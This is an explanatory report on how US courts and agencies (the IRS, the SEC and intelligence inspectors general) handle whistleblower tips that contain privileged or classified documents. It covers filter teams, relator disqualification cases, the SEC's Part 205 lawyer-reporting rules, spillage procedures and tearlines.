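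In *Hartpence v. Kinetic Concepts* (2013), the relators had taken privileged documents when they left the company, and their lawyers passed some to the government. Crowell & Moring's *All's Not Fair in FCA Wars* (2013) recounts that the government warned the lawyers that the documents might be privileged, but the lawyers quoted them in court filings without asking the judge. They argued that the company had since produced almost identical final versions. The judge disqualified the lawyers anyway and held that no proof of bad faith was necessary. A suit against the company by a relator named Geraldine Godecke was still running eight years later, when a magistrate judge issued an order on patient records in the US District Court for the Central District of California's *United States of America et al v. Kinetic Concepts, Inc* (2021).

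The InComm ruling is the most useful of these for anyone designing a screen, because a special master reconstructed what the lawyer had done. InComm claimed privilege over 59 of the 874 opened files. One lawyer, Benjamin Fox, had opened all 59. He labeled one "Attorney-Client" and then returned to it three times. Rogers's side replied that many of the 59 were duplicates or marked-up contracts and that Fox had seen them only briefly. The software had recorded each opening but could not show how long a file stayed on screen. Fox's own safeguard, a notepad with lawyers' names on it, was missing.

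Wallace did not require InComm to prove that Fox had used the material, since nobody could know what he had taken from it. He removed Fox from the case and made the firm pay for the special master, but he let the firm stay because no other lawyer there had opened the privileged files. Fox could have avoided the problem fairly cheaply by filtering out files with privilege labels, locking away the ones he found, or paying an outside company to do the first sort. Wallace also suggested a privilege team. Delaware had opposed Fox's removal because it feared the risk of sanctions would discourage lawyers from representing relators. That fear is reasonable, but keeping a proper log would have been a small burden for Fox.

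Relators who were lawyers have lost their own cases by revealing client confidences. Mark Bibi had been general counsel of Unilab, a laboratory company that Quest Diagnostics later bought. He and two other former executives formed a partnership and sued in 2005, alleging that Unilab had charged health plans below-cost prices in return for referrals of Medicare patients. New York's rules for lawyers allowed Bibi to reveal what he reasonably believed necessary to prevent a crime. In *Fair Laboratory Practices Assocs. v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2013), the Second Circuit accepted that he could have believed a crime was under way. But he had revealed confidences going back to 1996, although the current price agreements would have been enough, and his partners knew enough to sue without him.

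The court upheld the dismissal of the suit and barred all three men from bringing it again, because Bibi had told the other two so much that nobody could separate out what they knew independently. It also barred their outside lawyers, who had broken no rule themselves. The partners argued that they could at least sue Quest, which had never been Bibi's client. The argument failed because control of a company's privilege passes to its buyer.

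Donald Holmes was an outsider who represented Munich Re, an insurer fighting the shipbuilder Northrop Grumman in a London arbitration over damage from Hurricane Katrina. In June 2010 he sued Northrop Grumman as a relator, eventually seeking $2.5 billion. Three weeks later, a court ordered that the documents he was getting from the Navy be used only in the arbitration. He gave them to the Justice Department anyway and used them to support his own suit. For Munich Re, he argued that the Navy had already compensated Northrop Grumman for some of its losses, while in his own suit he argued that the company had obtained those payments by fraud.

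Holmes said that the department had asked Munich Re whether it objected to the disclosure, and that the insurer did not. But the department told the court that his conduct raised "serious ethical and professional responsibility concerns", and it declined to join the case. In *Holmes v. Northrop Grumman Corporation* (2015), Judge Halil Ozerden of the US District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi disqualified Holmes and permanently dismissed his claim. Otherwise, a trial would have relied on a record built mainly from his misconduct.

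None of these rulings took away the government's right to sue. In *Quest* and *Holmes*, the judges justified ending the relator's case by noting that the government could still sue to recover the public's money. That right offered little practical reassurance, because the government had already declined to join either suit.

An agency cannot assume that it is safe to read whatever it receives. In the InComm case, the state had not received any of the disputed privileged documents, and in *Hartpence*, the government had warned the relators' lawyers. The Second Circuit did not decide whether receiving Bibi's confidences would hurt the government's case, as Coopersmith, Homchick and Thurber (2013) note in *Influential Appeals Court Rejects Attempt by Former In-House Counsel*. They think the question could matter when a company lawyer goes straight to an agency without suing. According to another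 alert on JD Supra, the *Frazier* ruling is also a warning to government lawyers who accept possibly privileged documents without taking precautions.

### The tax authority's rules for informants

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, pays awards to informants and has detailed rules for dealing with insiders. In a notice to its lawyers, the IRS (2008) called the principle in *Burdeau* the "one bite" rule. The government may use what a private person brings it, even if the person obtained it illegally, as long as officials neither encouraged nor went along with the taking. The agency may accept the first delivery but must not send the informant back to get more documents.

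Under the same notice, staff were to assume that a current employee has access to privileged information and that the taxpayer has not waived the privilege, according to Finch McCranie's *IRS Tax Whistleblower Progress Continues with IRS Chief Counsel's Advice*. The IRS's *Whistleblower Taint Review Procedures* (2019) sometimes allow staff to interview a current employee to clarify what the employee has already sent, but staff should consult the agency's lawyers if the employee sends anything further.

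A specialist reads each submission before it goes to the investigators. If something looks privileged, the specialist should ask for a lawyer who has no part in the investigation and won't handle the case in court. This lawyer also looks for confidential communications between spouses, since an informant may be the taxpayer's ex-spouse, and for advice from accountants and other tax practitioners, which has its own privilege in civil cases.

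The IRS's *Whistleblower Claims in Field Collection* (2026), the current manual for staff who collect unpaid taxes, tells specialists to pass on only the untainted part of a claim and to decline a claim that is entirely tainted. A collection officer who receives whistleblower material from anyone other than these specialists must not read it, and the officer's case history must not mention a whistleblower. If privileged material reaches investigators anyway, the agency's lawyers may recommend assigning a new team or dropping the issue.

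The IRS has largely settled the notice problem in the informant's favor. It sends privileged papers back to its own Whistleblower Office, whereas the Justice Department returns them to the attorney they came from. The IRS's 2019 procedures don't have the taxpayer's lawyers check the screening, and the collection manual says specialists need not consult a lawyer on every claim. So if the specialist fails to recognize a privileged letter, the mistake may go unnoticed. Keeping the letters might also be a problem under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *Harbor Healthcare*, but a company can't demand the return of papers it doesn't know the government has.

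This caution can cost informants money, because the IRS pays no award for information it excludes as tainted, according to its *Additional important considerations when submitting a whistleblower claim*. The agency invites informants to explain why they think a document isn't privileged, but those hoping for an award have a financial interest in the answer.

The strictest rule covers people who currently represent the taxpayer before the IRS, such as an outside accountant handling an audit. The IRS generally refuses their information and, once they have offered it, stops dealing with them as representatives. Employees who inform on their company can't represent it in the matter either. To protect the informant's identity, the IRS won't tell the company why it has excluded someone, which leaves the informant to explain. A tax manager who can suddenly no longer attend meetings about the company's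 audit may struggle to give an explanation that doesn't raise suspicion.

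## How does the SEC screen tips that may contain privileged documents?

Like the IRS, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants, some of whom send it privileged documents. At the IRS, a specialist reads each submission before investigators receive it. The SEC has published almost nothing about who does this screening for its own tips, and under its written instructions to staff, an investigator may well be the first person to notice a lawyer's letter in a tip.

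### From the form to the investigator

Suppose the chemical company sells shares to the public and has assured investors that its storage tank passed every safety test. That could be securities fraud, so the technician decides to tell the SEC. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* requires anyone who wants an award to use the agency's online portal or to mail or fax a paper form. The SEC estimates on its *Form TCR* (short for "tip, complaint or referral") that the form takes an hour and a half to fill in. According to the SEC's privacy assessment of the system, the technician must name a person or company and describe the wrongdoing, and may upload documents. A whistleblower who has a lawyer can stay anonymous.

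The SEC's tip form is the first chance to catch a privileged document. In the 2011 version, which it has since revised, the SEC asked tipsters to identify anything they had obtained from an attorney or in a conversation where an attorney was present. A careful answer would let intake staff set such material aside before opening it. But a tipster may not know that the author of a memo from "Risk and Compliance" is a lawyer, and someone hoping for an award has a reason not to find out.

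The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* warns people that the agency may use what they send in any proceeding it takes part in, and may share it with other agencies, including foreign ones. A privileged letter that nobody catches could therefore be used or shared in the same way. The National Law Review's *What Type Evidence Should I Provide to SEC Whistleblower Office*, which gives advice from whistleblowers' lawyers, tells readers to leave out emails containing legal advice because the SEC doesn't want them. It is much less strict about trade secrets, and suggests that a good lead may be worth sending even if that breaks the company's confidentiality policy.

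Staff have another chance to catch privileged material when they decide where to send the tip. Under the SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), a handbook for investigators revised on February 24, 2026, staff assess tips for apparent reliability, detail and possible violations of securities law. Privilege isn't among the criteria. A tip that looks credible, probative and substantive usually goes to investigators at headquarters, in a regional office or in a specialized unit, who may open a "matter under inquiry", the step before a full investigation. If the SEC is already investigating the company, the tip generally goes to the staff on that case, the people a filter team would most want to keep from seeing the lawyer's email.

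Investigators can also find tips themselves. The SEC encourages them to search the tip database periodically and before important decisions, and they may request any related tip they find. An intake officer who spotted the lawyer's email would therefore have to restrict access to it in the database as well as decline to forward it. The SEC requires something similar for banks' reports of suspicious transactions, which staff must keep separate from other material and mark as sensitive, but its instructions on tips contain no such requirement for privileged files.

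The SEC would need many people to read every tip closely. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 whistleblower tips that year. Two people sent about 12,000, or 44 percent, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. Everyone else sent about 15,000, or some 60 every working day. The law firm Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* put the comparable figure at about 11,000 in each of the two previous years.

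The SEC wouldn't need to read every tip equally closely. Whistleblowers classed more than half of the 2025 tips as market manipulation or fraudulent investment offerings, which outsiders can often see. Another 11 percent, or about 3,000 tips, concerned companies' disclosures and accounts. An insider who reports on those is more likely to have seen legal advice, so a screener short of time could start there. The annual report has no figures on how many tips came with documents or how many raised a question of privilege.

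### Tips that skip the intake desk

Some tips reach investigators without first passing through intake. *Mutiny for a Bounty* (2024), by law professors Strauss and Grundfest, cites research by Alexander Platt suggesting that many successful tips go directly to SEC enforcement attorneys from whistleblowers' lawyers who used to work at the agency. A lawyer who once worked with an investigator can phone, outline the case and email the best documents the same afternoon.

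A filter team at the intake desk can't screen files that a whistleblower sends directly to an investigator. The whistleblower still has to submit the tip formally to qualify for an award, so the SEC probably receives many of these files twice. Screening the second copy is useless if the investigator has already read the first.

The award rules also encourage whistleblowers' lawyers to contact investigators directly, because the SEC rejects a claim if the information never reached enforcement staff or if they didn't use it. Lawyers who used to work at the SEC know whom to call. They can also recognize privileged documents, and many presumably remove them before sending the tip, but no neutral party checks their choices.

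The obvious fix is to tell investigators to send any documents they receive this way to the intake desk unopened. Investigators would lose a little time but could still take the phone call.

### What the SEC won't pay for

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in a case that brings sanctions of more than $1 million. The whistleblower must have supplied original information, which must, among other things, come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis. The exclusions in Rule 21F-4(b)(4) include information obtained through a communication covered by attorney-client privilege and information that lawyers obtained by representing a client. For example, a technician who submitted a lawyer's email about valves and described a failed test would normally earn nothing for the email, but could still earn an award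 for the firsthand account of the test.

When it adopted the rule in 2011, the SEC explained that companies are more likely to obey securities law if they can ask a lawyer about it, and that paying lawyers to inform on clients could discourage companies from asking. Strauss and Grundfest point out that the SEC made no similar exclusion for what people tell doctors, clergy or spouses.

The SEC may still receive material that the exclusion bars it from paying for. An angry technician who doesn't care about money, or who has never heard of the rule, has no reason to leave the email out.

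A whistleblower can still receive an award for privileged information if a lawyer would be allowed to disclose it under the SEC's rules for attorneys, under a state's rules, or "otherwise". The SEC's rules, known as Part 205, were written after the energy company Enron collapsed and Congress told the agency to set minimum standards for lawyers who practice before it. They apply to lawyers who represent companies that issue securities. Their main requirement is that a lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation must report it to more senior people in the company, and to the board if necessary.

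Part 205 also permits these lawyers to reveal confidences to the SEC without the client's consent, to the extent they reasonably believe necessary, for three purposes. The first is to prevent a material violation that is likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The second is to stop the company from committing perjury or fraud in an SEC proceeding. The third is to repair the damage from a violation that has caused, or may cause, such an injury, if the lawyer's services were used to further it. If the chemical company's lawyer drafted the false statement about the tank and investors lost a lot of money on it, the third would probably apply, and the lawyer could then send the SEC the company's confidences and be paid for them.

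The phrase "reasonably believe necessary" sets a real limit. Mark Bibi, the former general counsel in the *Quest* case, lost his suit because he disclosed more than a similar limit in New York's rules allowed.

Many states forbid lawyers to make disclosures that Part 205 permits. Strauss and Grundfest name California and New York, where many public companies and their lawyers work. The SEC maintains that Part 205 prevails over conflicting state rules and that no state may discipline a lawyer who follows it in good faith. North Carolina's bar has accepted that its lawyers may report to the SEC under Part 205. But in 2013 the New York County Lawyers' Association concluded that lawyers may not disclose clients' information for a bounty in breach of state rules. A New York lawyer who relies on Part 205 therefore risks their career if the SEC is wrong about its own powers.

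### When investigators find a privileged document

Section 4.2 of the SEC's manual contains the main instructions for staff who come across privileged material. It is about inadvertent production, as when a company answering a subpoena sends a lawyer's letter by mistake.

Before deciding what to do with such a letter, staff should consult supervisors at the level of assistant director or above, along with the agency's professional ethics lawyer. In some cases they should also consult more senior officials, such as the chief litigation counsel. If staff discovered the mistake themselves, they should generally notify the producing party promptly through its lawyer. They should not assume that the mistake waived the privilege, because under the Federal Rules of Evidence a company keeps its privilege after an accidental disclosure if it took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to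 correct it.

The SEC then has to decide whether to return, delete, sequester or use the letter. Under its manual, the choice depends on privilege law, court procedure rules and the relevant state's professional rules. State rules differ, and in some states a lawyer's duties depend on whether the lawyer knew about the mistake before reading the document. An investigator who stops reading at the letterhead may therefore be in a better position than one who reads the whole letter before calling a supervisor.

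If staff agree to delete or return the letter, the company must first promise in writing to keep a copy until the matter is over. It must also acknowledge that copies may remain on the SEC's backup systems and, if it claims privilege, promptly supply a log entry. Debevoise's *New SEC Enforcement Cookbook Serves Up A More Transparent Wells Process* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that defends companies, suggests that the company must keep a copy in case staff want to challenge the privilege claim later. The SEC also dropped the 2017 manual's line that staff typically told the company whether they planned to return, sequester or use the document.

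These instructions fit a whistleblower's tip badly. The technician sent the lawyer's email deliberately, and the company didn't send it at all. If the technician counts as the producing party, staff would be notifying someone who already knows. The manual does cover cases where the producing party isn't the privilege holder, but it only requires staff to consult the same supervisors and ethics lawyer about "whether additional steps should be taken". The SEC leaves them to decide whether to take steps such as telling the company, at the risk of exposing the whistleblower, or setting up a filter team.

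Section 4.2.1 of the 2026 manual covers companies that want to hand over documents quickly, before checking them for privilege. Staff can accept the documents if doing so will help the investigation, and the company signs a model agreement. The company takes sole responsibility for finding its privileged documents and promises not to argue later that reading them tainted the investigation. Strauss and Grundfest took the equivalent section of the 2017 manual to mean that SEC filter teams would do the checking. The SEC can't protect itself this way against a whistleblower's documents, because the whistleblower can't waive the company's right to complain of taint, and the company can't sign an agreement about documents it doesn't know the SEC has.

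SEC staff need approval from the director or a deputy director of enforcement before they ask a company to waive its privilege. The sections on tips and on inadvertent production contain no comparable requirement for reading the same material when it comes from an insider.

The manual's table of contents has no entry for filter teams. Its instructions on tips and on inadvertent production don't explain when the SEC forms one for a whistleblower's files, who serves on it, or whether its members may come from the investigators' own office. They also don't specify who settles a doubtful privilege claim when the company is absent, or what happens to the privileged files afterwards. The best public description of the practice comes from a 2021 handbook for securities lawyers, which Strauss and Grundfest quote. When staff know that a whistleblower's documents "present privilege issues", they set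 up a taint team to keep privileged ones from investigators as far as possible, so the screening depends on someone noticing the problem first.

A company may now have a better chance of noticing that the SEC has its privileged documents. Before recommending charges, SEC staff usually send the company a warning called a Wells notice. Under the 2026 manual, they should also make reasonable efforts to let the recipient see relevant parts of the investigative file, subject to confidentiality. Debevoise thinks it is unclear whether staff will withhold only what the whistleblower supplied or anything that might hint at the whistleblower's identity. Either approach could keep the company from seeing the privileged documents, and the investigation is nearly finished by this stage.

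### The search terms in *Lek*

The fullest public account of SEC screening concerns documents from a search warrant. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al* (Cote, 2018), a federal judge in New York had to decide whether to remove the SEC's entire trial team because it had received communications between a defendant and its lawyers.

The SEC had been investigating Avalon, a day-trading firm based in Kiev, since 2013. In August 2015, federal prosecutors in New Jersey told the agency that they had obtained Avalon's email account with a warrant. Before accepting a copy, the SEC sent the prosecutors a list of search terms so that they could hold back potentially privileged documents. The list included the names, firms and email domains of the lawyers the SEC knew were representing its targets.

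The prosecutors delivered three discs. An SEC attorney opened one and saw a document containing a search term, so the agency sent all three back. In October, the prosecutors delivered 34,000 documents that they were supposed to have rescreened, but an SEC attorney saw another document containing a search term. This time the SEC's own technology staff ran the search and found 52 documents containing a term. A filter attorney read them, decided that 18 were not privileged, and withheld the other 34 from the investigators.

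The worst failure came with the third delivery, in December, after the SEC asked for the files in their original format. Emails and their attachments now arrived as 51,000 separate records. The prosecutors had held back emails that contained a search term, but they held back an attachment only if it contained a term itself. If Avalon's owner had emailed notes to his lawyer, the SEC could receive the notes without the email showing that they had gone to a lawyer.

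Nobody noticed the problem for almost two years, until the SEC gave the defendants a copy of the files in October 2017 and Avalon's lawyer pointed out an agreement that might be privileged. The SEC then identified about 330 attachments that had become separated from their emails in this way. Avalon listed 28 documents as potentially privileged, including 25 of those attachments, and eventually claimed privilege over four.

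An SEC attorney had read one of the four documents, fifteen pages of notes by Avalon's owner that didn't show who wrote them or that a lawyer had received them. Two others were tables that a paralegal had prepared, with "Confidential & Privileged" at the foot of every page. The search terms Cote described were all names and domains, but a search for "privileged" should have caught both tables.

Cote let the trial team stay on the case. She credited the SEC with caution, suspected that Avalon's motion was tactical, and found that Avalon had not shown how the documents hurt it. Her ruling was more lenient than the one in InComm, where the company didn't have to prove that anyone had used its documents. The SEC had a good record to show Cote, including the two occasions when its attorneys saw a stray document and stopped reading.

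In December 2017, Cote approved a new protocol for the account. An SEC filter team would search for the terms and set aside anything that might be privileged until Avalon agreed that it wasn't or the court ruled. In the meantime, the trial team could keep only emails discussing layering, a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders to mislead other traders and then cancels them. Avalon had failed to hand over those emails when the SEC subpoenaed them, and it didn't claim they were privileged.

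The *Lek* protocol would be harder to use on a whistleblower's folder. The SEC had spent two years learning who Avalon's lawyers were, whereas an intake officer with a new tip may not know any of the company's lawyers. The agency could ask the whistleblower for a list, but it would cover only the lawyers the whistleblower had heard of. Separated attachments would be a bigger problem. People who copy files from a shared drive mostly get loose documents, such as a draft or a memo that someone saved out of an email, and searching for lawyers' names won't connect these to the emails they came with. Avalon's own lawyer found the mistake in *Lek*, but when a tip is confidential, the company's lawyers never see the files.

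### Strauss and Grundfest's critique

Strauss and Grundfest accuse the SEC of contradicting itself. The agency claims that Part 205 overrides state confidentiality rules, so lawyers may send it clients' secrets without fear of punishment. Yet it also uses filter teams to keep such secrets from its investigators. The two argue that the SEC would hardly need these teams if it trusted its own claim.

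They consider some replies the SEC might make. A lawyer's tip could fall outside Part 205, though they think this would be rare because the rule is so broad. A lawyer who sends a large batch of files could accidentally include unrelated privileged ones. They think the SEC probably keeps filter teams as insurance in case a court rejects its claim to override state law.

The contradiction is smaller than Strauss and Grundfest suggest because, as they acknowledge, Part 205 and privilege cover different issues. Part 205 concerns whether a state may punish a lawyer for talking. Privilege determines whether the company can keep its lawyer's email out of evidence, and federal courts decide that under federal law in securities cases. Part 205 also doesn't apply to the technician, who isn't a lawyer. Even if the SEC is entirely right about state conduct rules, it could still need somebody to screen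 the technician's folder.

Their argument against the override itself is stronger. Congress told the SEC to write minimum standards for lawyers but didn't expressly let it displace state rules, and states have traditionally regulated the profession. The law's sponsors talked about lawyers reporting up inside the company. The SEC also doesn't claim to override foreign countries' confidentiality rules, although the same statute doesn't distinguish between foreign and American lawyers. Grundfest is not a neutral observer, because he signed a letter disputing the SEC's authority while the agency was drafting the rule. Courts have had few chances to settle the question in two decades because a company seldom learns that its lawyer was the informant.

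The professors are also right that outsiders can't tell who serves on the SEC's filter teams. Outsiders have some reason to doubt the agency's internal barriers, since enforcement staff once had access to memos by its adjudication staff, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *NCLA v. SEC* (2025). But this secrecy also weakens the professors' case that the SEC screens badly. They write that it appears to borrow enforcement attorneys for each filter team, and also that nobody outside the agency knows how it staffs them. In *Lek*, the SEC had a filter attorney, and a judge was satisfied with the agency's conduct.

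Strauss and Grundfest make four recommendations. The SEC should give up its claim to override state rules, either by removing lawyers' permission to report to it or by limiting that permission to what state law allows. If it won't, it should at least stop paying for information that lawyers disclose in breach of those rules. Its filter teams should be at least as rigorous and open as the Justice Department's, which would require a specialized team and published procedures. It should warn whistleblowers prominently that it does not accept or pay for privileged information. Its filter teams should also search more carefully for disguised privileged information.

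The second of these is the easiest to accept, because the SEC could publish its procedures without revealing anything about a particular whistleblower. Publishing them would also help the agency in court. Cote could credit the SEC's caution only because its staff had explained each step to her.

The fourth recommendation, that filter teams vet and corroborate their sources, is much harder to carry out. A lawyer can pass a tip through a friend or send it anonymously through another lawyer. Strauss and Grundfest admit that investigators often can't tell from a tip whether it came from an unhappy employee or from the lawyer investigating that employee, since both have read the same documents. The SEC also lets whistleblowers with lawyers stay anonymous, and a filter team that insists on knowing how someone got a document will frighten off some honest employees along with the dishonest lawyers.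 Strauss and Grundfest also expect that the prominent warning in their third recommendation would lead more people to disguise what they send, which makes the fourth more necessary.

### Would the SEC lose good evidence?

The main objection to turning away lawyers' tips is that the SEC would lose some of its best evidence. A company's lawyer may be the only person who knows both what the company did and what it told investors. Strauss and Grundfest concede that their proposals could reduce the number of violations lawyers report, and that lawyers have excellent information. They quote a 2007 remark by Linda Thomsen, then the SEC's head of enforcement, that the law disfavors privileges because "they interfere with fact-finding". If the SEC followed state rules, the loss could be greatest in New York and California, where it has the most companies to police.

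The professors reply that this may be good policy but that only Congress can adopt it. They answer the legal question but don't say how much evidence the public would lose.

The loss might be modest, since the underlying facts aren't privileged. A company that wants credit for cooperating with the SEC must disclose the relevant facts its lawyers learned, even if it withholds their interview notes. But the SEC has to know there is something to ask about, and when only the lawyers have put the facts together, a lawyer's tip may be the only warning it gets. As the SEC recognized in 2011, though, accepting such tips may discourage managers from seeking legal advice if they think the company's lawyer might sell a confidence for several million dollars.

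The SEC could estimate the loss, because it knows which of its cases began with a lawyer's tip. Its 2025 annual report breaks tips down by subject and country, but not by the informant's profession.

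## How do intelligence agencies handle disclosures that contain too much classified material?

Intelligence agencies focus on who may read a document, because a reader without the right clearance does harm just by opening something like the Top Secret annex in the chemical company technician's folder. An investigator with the right permissions can read a secret report and then investigate the wrongdoing it describes without tainting the case.

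According to DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, people may receive classified information only if they are eligible (which generally means holding a clearance at the right level), need the information for their job ("need to know"), and have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Agencies also divide their most sensitive secrets into compartments, each with its own approved readers. An official with a Top Secret clearance may still be barred from reading a particular Top Secret report.

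A clearance doesn't override legal privilege, so an office that investigates defense contractors may need a filter team as well.

### The route to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence employees and contractors a lawful way to bring classified complaints to Congress. Those at the National Security Agency (NSA) and several other agencies could take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the government. In 2010, Congress created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, which now has 18 member organizations. This inspector general reports to the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates those organizations, but can be dismissed only by the president.

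Section 3033(k)(5) of Title 50 of the US Code, available in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, sets out the current procedure for reporting an urgent concern. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or a reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern. Disagreements over policy do not qualify as urgent concerns.

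Suppose an analyst wants to tell Congress that an agency is intercepting calls illegally. Once the analyst gives the inspector general a written complaint and confirms that they intend to report it to Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, it goes to the Director, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees with any comments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* describes the rule before Congress amended the law in December 2024, when the 14 days began as soon as the inspector general received the complaint.

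If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the analyst may still go to the committees. The analyst must first notify the Director through the inspector general, then get and follow the Director's instructions for contacting the committees securely. Congress set no deadline for these instructions and barred courts from reviewing what the Director or the inspector general does under the procedure. A Director can therefore delay a complaint about their own conduct by not answering, though the analyst may meanwhile tell the committees that the complaint exists and when it was filed.

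Congress has also limited the executive branch's power to block complaints. In 2019, an intelligence employee complained about a phone call between President Trump and a foreign leader. The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the Director didn't have to forward the complaint because the call had nothing to do with an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* traces this and other changes to the law.

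Few people use the procedure. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, and none went to Congress, according to its *Semiannual Report* (2026). The inspector general decided three were not urgent. Two complainants were ineligible, one withdrew, and one complaint was still open. One of the ineligible complainants had accused a defense contractor of using Top Secret information to make supposedly unclassified products for foreign militaries. This person's employer was outside the intelligence community, so the inspector general referred the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies.

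### Getting the complaint to a cleared reader

An agency can't refuse to show the inspector general a document merely because of its classification or compartment. The inspector general must make sure staff have the clearances their work requires. The Director may stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must give the committees the reasons within seven days.

In practice, the inspector general has limited access to records. Christopher Fox, who has held the post since October 2025, reports that his office has no technical means of opening most records outside the Director's own organization. It often has to request them from people who may work closely with or for those it is investigating. Fox warned that this creates opportunities to conceal evidence and causes delays that can affect urgent-concern cases.

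The sender may not have a clearance either. Members of the general public made 101 of the 318 complaints that the inspector general's hotline opened in those six months. Since the December 2024 amendments, someone without a clearance can give classified information to the inspector general without breaking secrecy law, as long as they follow the applicable security procedures. The protection doesn't cover removing or keeping the documents, so if the technician had taken the annex home, that could still be an offense.

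The hotline accepts both classified and unclassified email. People can also phone, write, fax, use a secure web form, walk in, or leave papers in a drop box at some of the Director's buildings. The Pentagon's inspector general tells people not to put classified information in its public web form and offers separate channels on classified networks. Someone who can't reach those networks can send an unclassified outline and arrange to deliver the rest in person, so the recipient can find a cleared reader before the classified material arrives.

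### When a file arrives on the wrong system

If the technician emails the Top Secret annex to a safety regulator's ordinary inbox, the result is spillage, meaning classified information has reached a system or person not authorized to hold it. Agencies had no national policy on spillage until the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for government systems that handle secrets, issued the *National Policy on Classified Information Spillage* (2006). The committee's *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) then listed minimum steps.

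As soon as the regulator's staff suspect a spill, they must tell their security managers, an incident response center, and the information owner, here the military office responsible for the annex. They make a quick preliminary inquiry, and if it confirms that the annex is in the wrong place, they immediately isolate it, probably by locking the inbox and stopping anyone from forwarding the email. While doing this, they should consider whether the annex is evidence and whether isolating it could disrupt an investigation.

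A team that includes the security managers, the information owner and, where appropriate, law enforcement then traces the copies. The team has to find out which servers the email passed through, where the annex is now, and who had access to it. It also asks whether the military classified the annex properly and whether further inquiry would increase the damage, since a search could draw attention to a file that nobody had noticed.

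The simplest way to clean the system is to delete the annex normally, but someone with the right software may be able to recover it. Staff can instead use approved tools to make the file unrecoverable, erase the whole drive, or give up the drive. They can also relabel the drive as Top Secret and move it to a secure system. The choice depends on the sensitivity of the annex, the owner's requirements, the cost, and how badly the agency needs the equipment. If the drive stays under the agency's control, full cleaning can usually wait, as long as nobody unauthorized can access the annex.

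Relabeling is usually the best choice for a whistleblower's file because deleting the file might destroy the only available evidence. But if the inbox also holds hundreds of unrelated complaints, moving everything to a Top Secret system would keep those complaints from the staff who need them. The regulator would do better to make a verified copy of the annex on a secure system and then remove the original from the inbox.

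The committee wrote its instruction mainly for security incidents and made no special arrangements for whistleblowers. Staff must immediately notify the information owner and include it in the inquiry, but the owner may be the office the whistleblower is accusing. The team must also determine who was responsible for the spill. Yet the law forbids the intelligence community's inspector general to identify an employee who complains, unless the employee consents, the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable, or the disclosure is to a Justice Department official deciding whether to prosecute. An inspector general could have security staff describe the spill to the owner without mentioning the complaint, but the owner might still guess who sent the annex.

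The committee also left open whether someone who has accidentally read a secret may continue with the investigation. Agencies commonly ask such a person to sign a promise not to disclose it, and they can also authorize the person to read it. Inspectors general have published little about how they choose between these options, who decides, or what happens to the complaint in the meantime. Removing the investigator, as a judge might after a breach of privilege, would often achieve little, because the investigator would still know the secret and a replacement would have to learn it too.

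### The records the NSA couldn't sort

Sometimes an agency can't separate what it may keep from what it may not. This happened to the NSA in 2018, in a case that didn't involve a whistleblower. Under a 2015 law, the NSA could obtain court orders requiring phone companies to supply records of calls and texts connected with particular targets. The records showed which numbers had been in contact and when, but not the content of the calls or texts. Analysts noticed irregularities in the data, and the agency found it had received some records it had no authority to have.

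On May 23, 2018, the NSA began deleting all the records it had acquired under this authority since 2015. It explained in a public statement on June 28 that it could not identify and isolate the records it was entitled to keep. By the government's count, the agency had received more than 500 million records in 2017 alone.

Deleting everything was practical for the NSA because it could ask the phone companies for some of the records again. An agency that deletes a whistleblower's folder may have no safe way to replace it. Deletion also didn't stop the errors. The NSA received more unauthorized records that October and later suspended the program.

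### Making a secret fact usable

Investigators often need only one fact from a classified document. The simplest way to release it is redaction, in which an official blacks out the classified passages and leaves the rest. This preserves the author's wording, but the remaining text may be hard to follow, and a reader can't tell whether the missing words would change its meaning.

Intelligence agencies also write tearlines, which are versions of a report that more people may read. Traditionally, the author put this version below a line on the page, so that someone could tear it off and pass it on. A tearline keeps the substance of the report but leaves out how the agency learned it. Suppose that a foreign chemical plant has the same faulty valves as the technician's company, and that a secret report contains this sentence:

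> A maintenance supervisor we recruited in January photographed the March 3 test log, which shows that two relief valves on Tank 7 failed.

The tearline might read:

> Two relief valves on a storage tank at the plant failed a pressure test in early March.

A safety official can use the second sentence to warn other plants with the same valves. It omits the supervisor and the photograph. It also leaves the date and the tank number vague, because perhaps only three people handled that log on March 3. But the official cannot judge from it how reliable the source is. And if only the supervisor knew about the failure, even the tearline would expose the source, and the agency might have to withhold the fact entirely.

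The agency that produced the report normally writes or approves the tearline, because an outsider may not recognize which details are secret. The government made the same argument about judges in the Natanson case. But an agency accused of wrongdoing can leave out embarrassing facts and cite secrecy as the reason.

Inspectors general face a similar choice when they publish their own findings. Fox's office used to issue an unclassified report with a secret annex, but it now writes two complete versions so that each makes sense without the other. Even so, when the unclassified version was released in May 2026, 12 of the 30 new recommendations were available only in the classified one.

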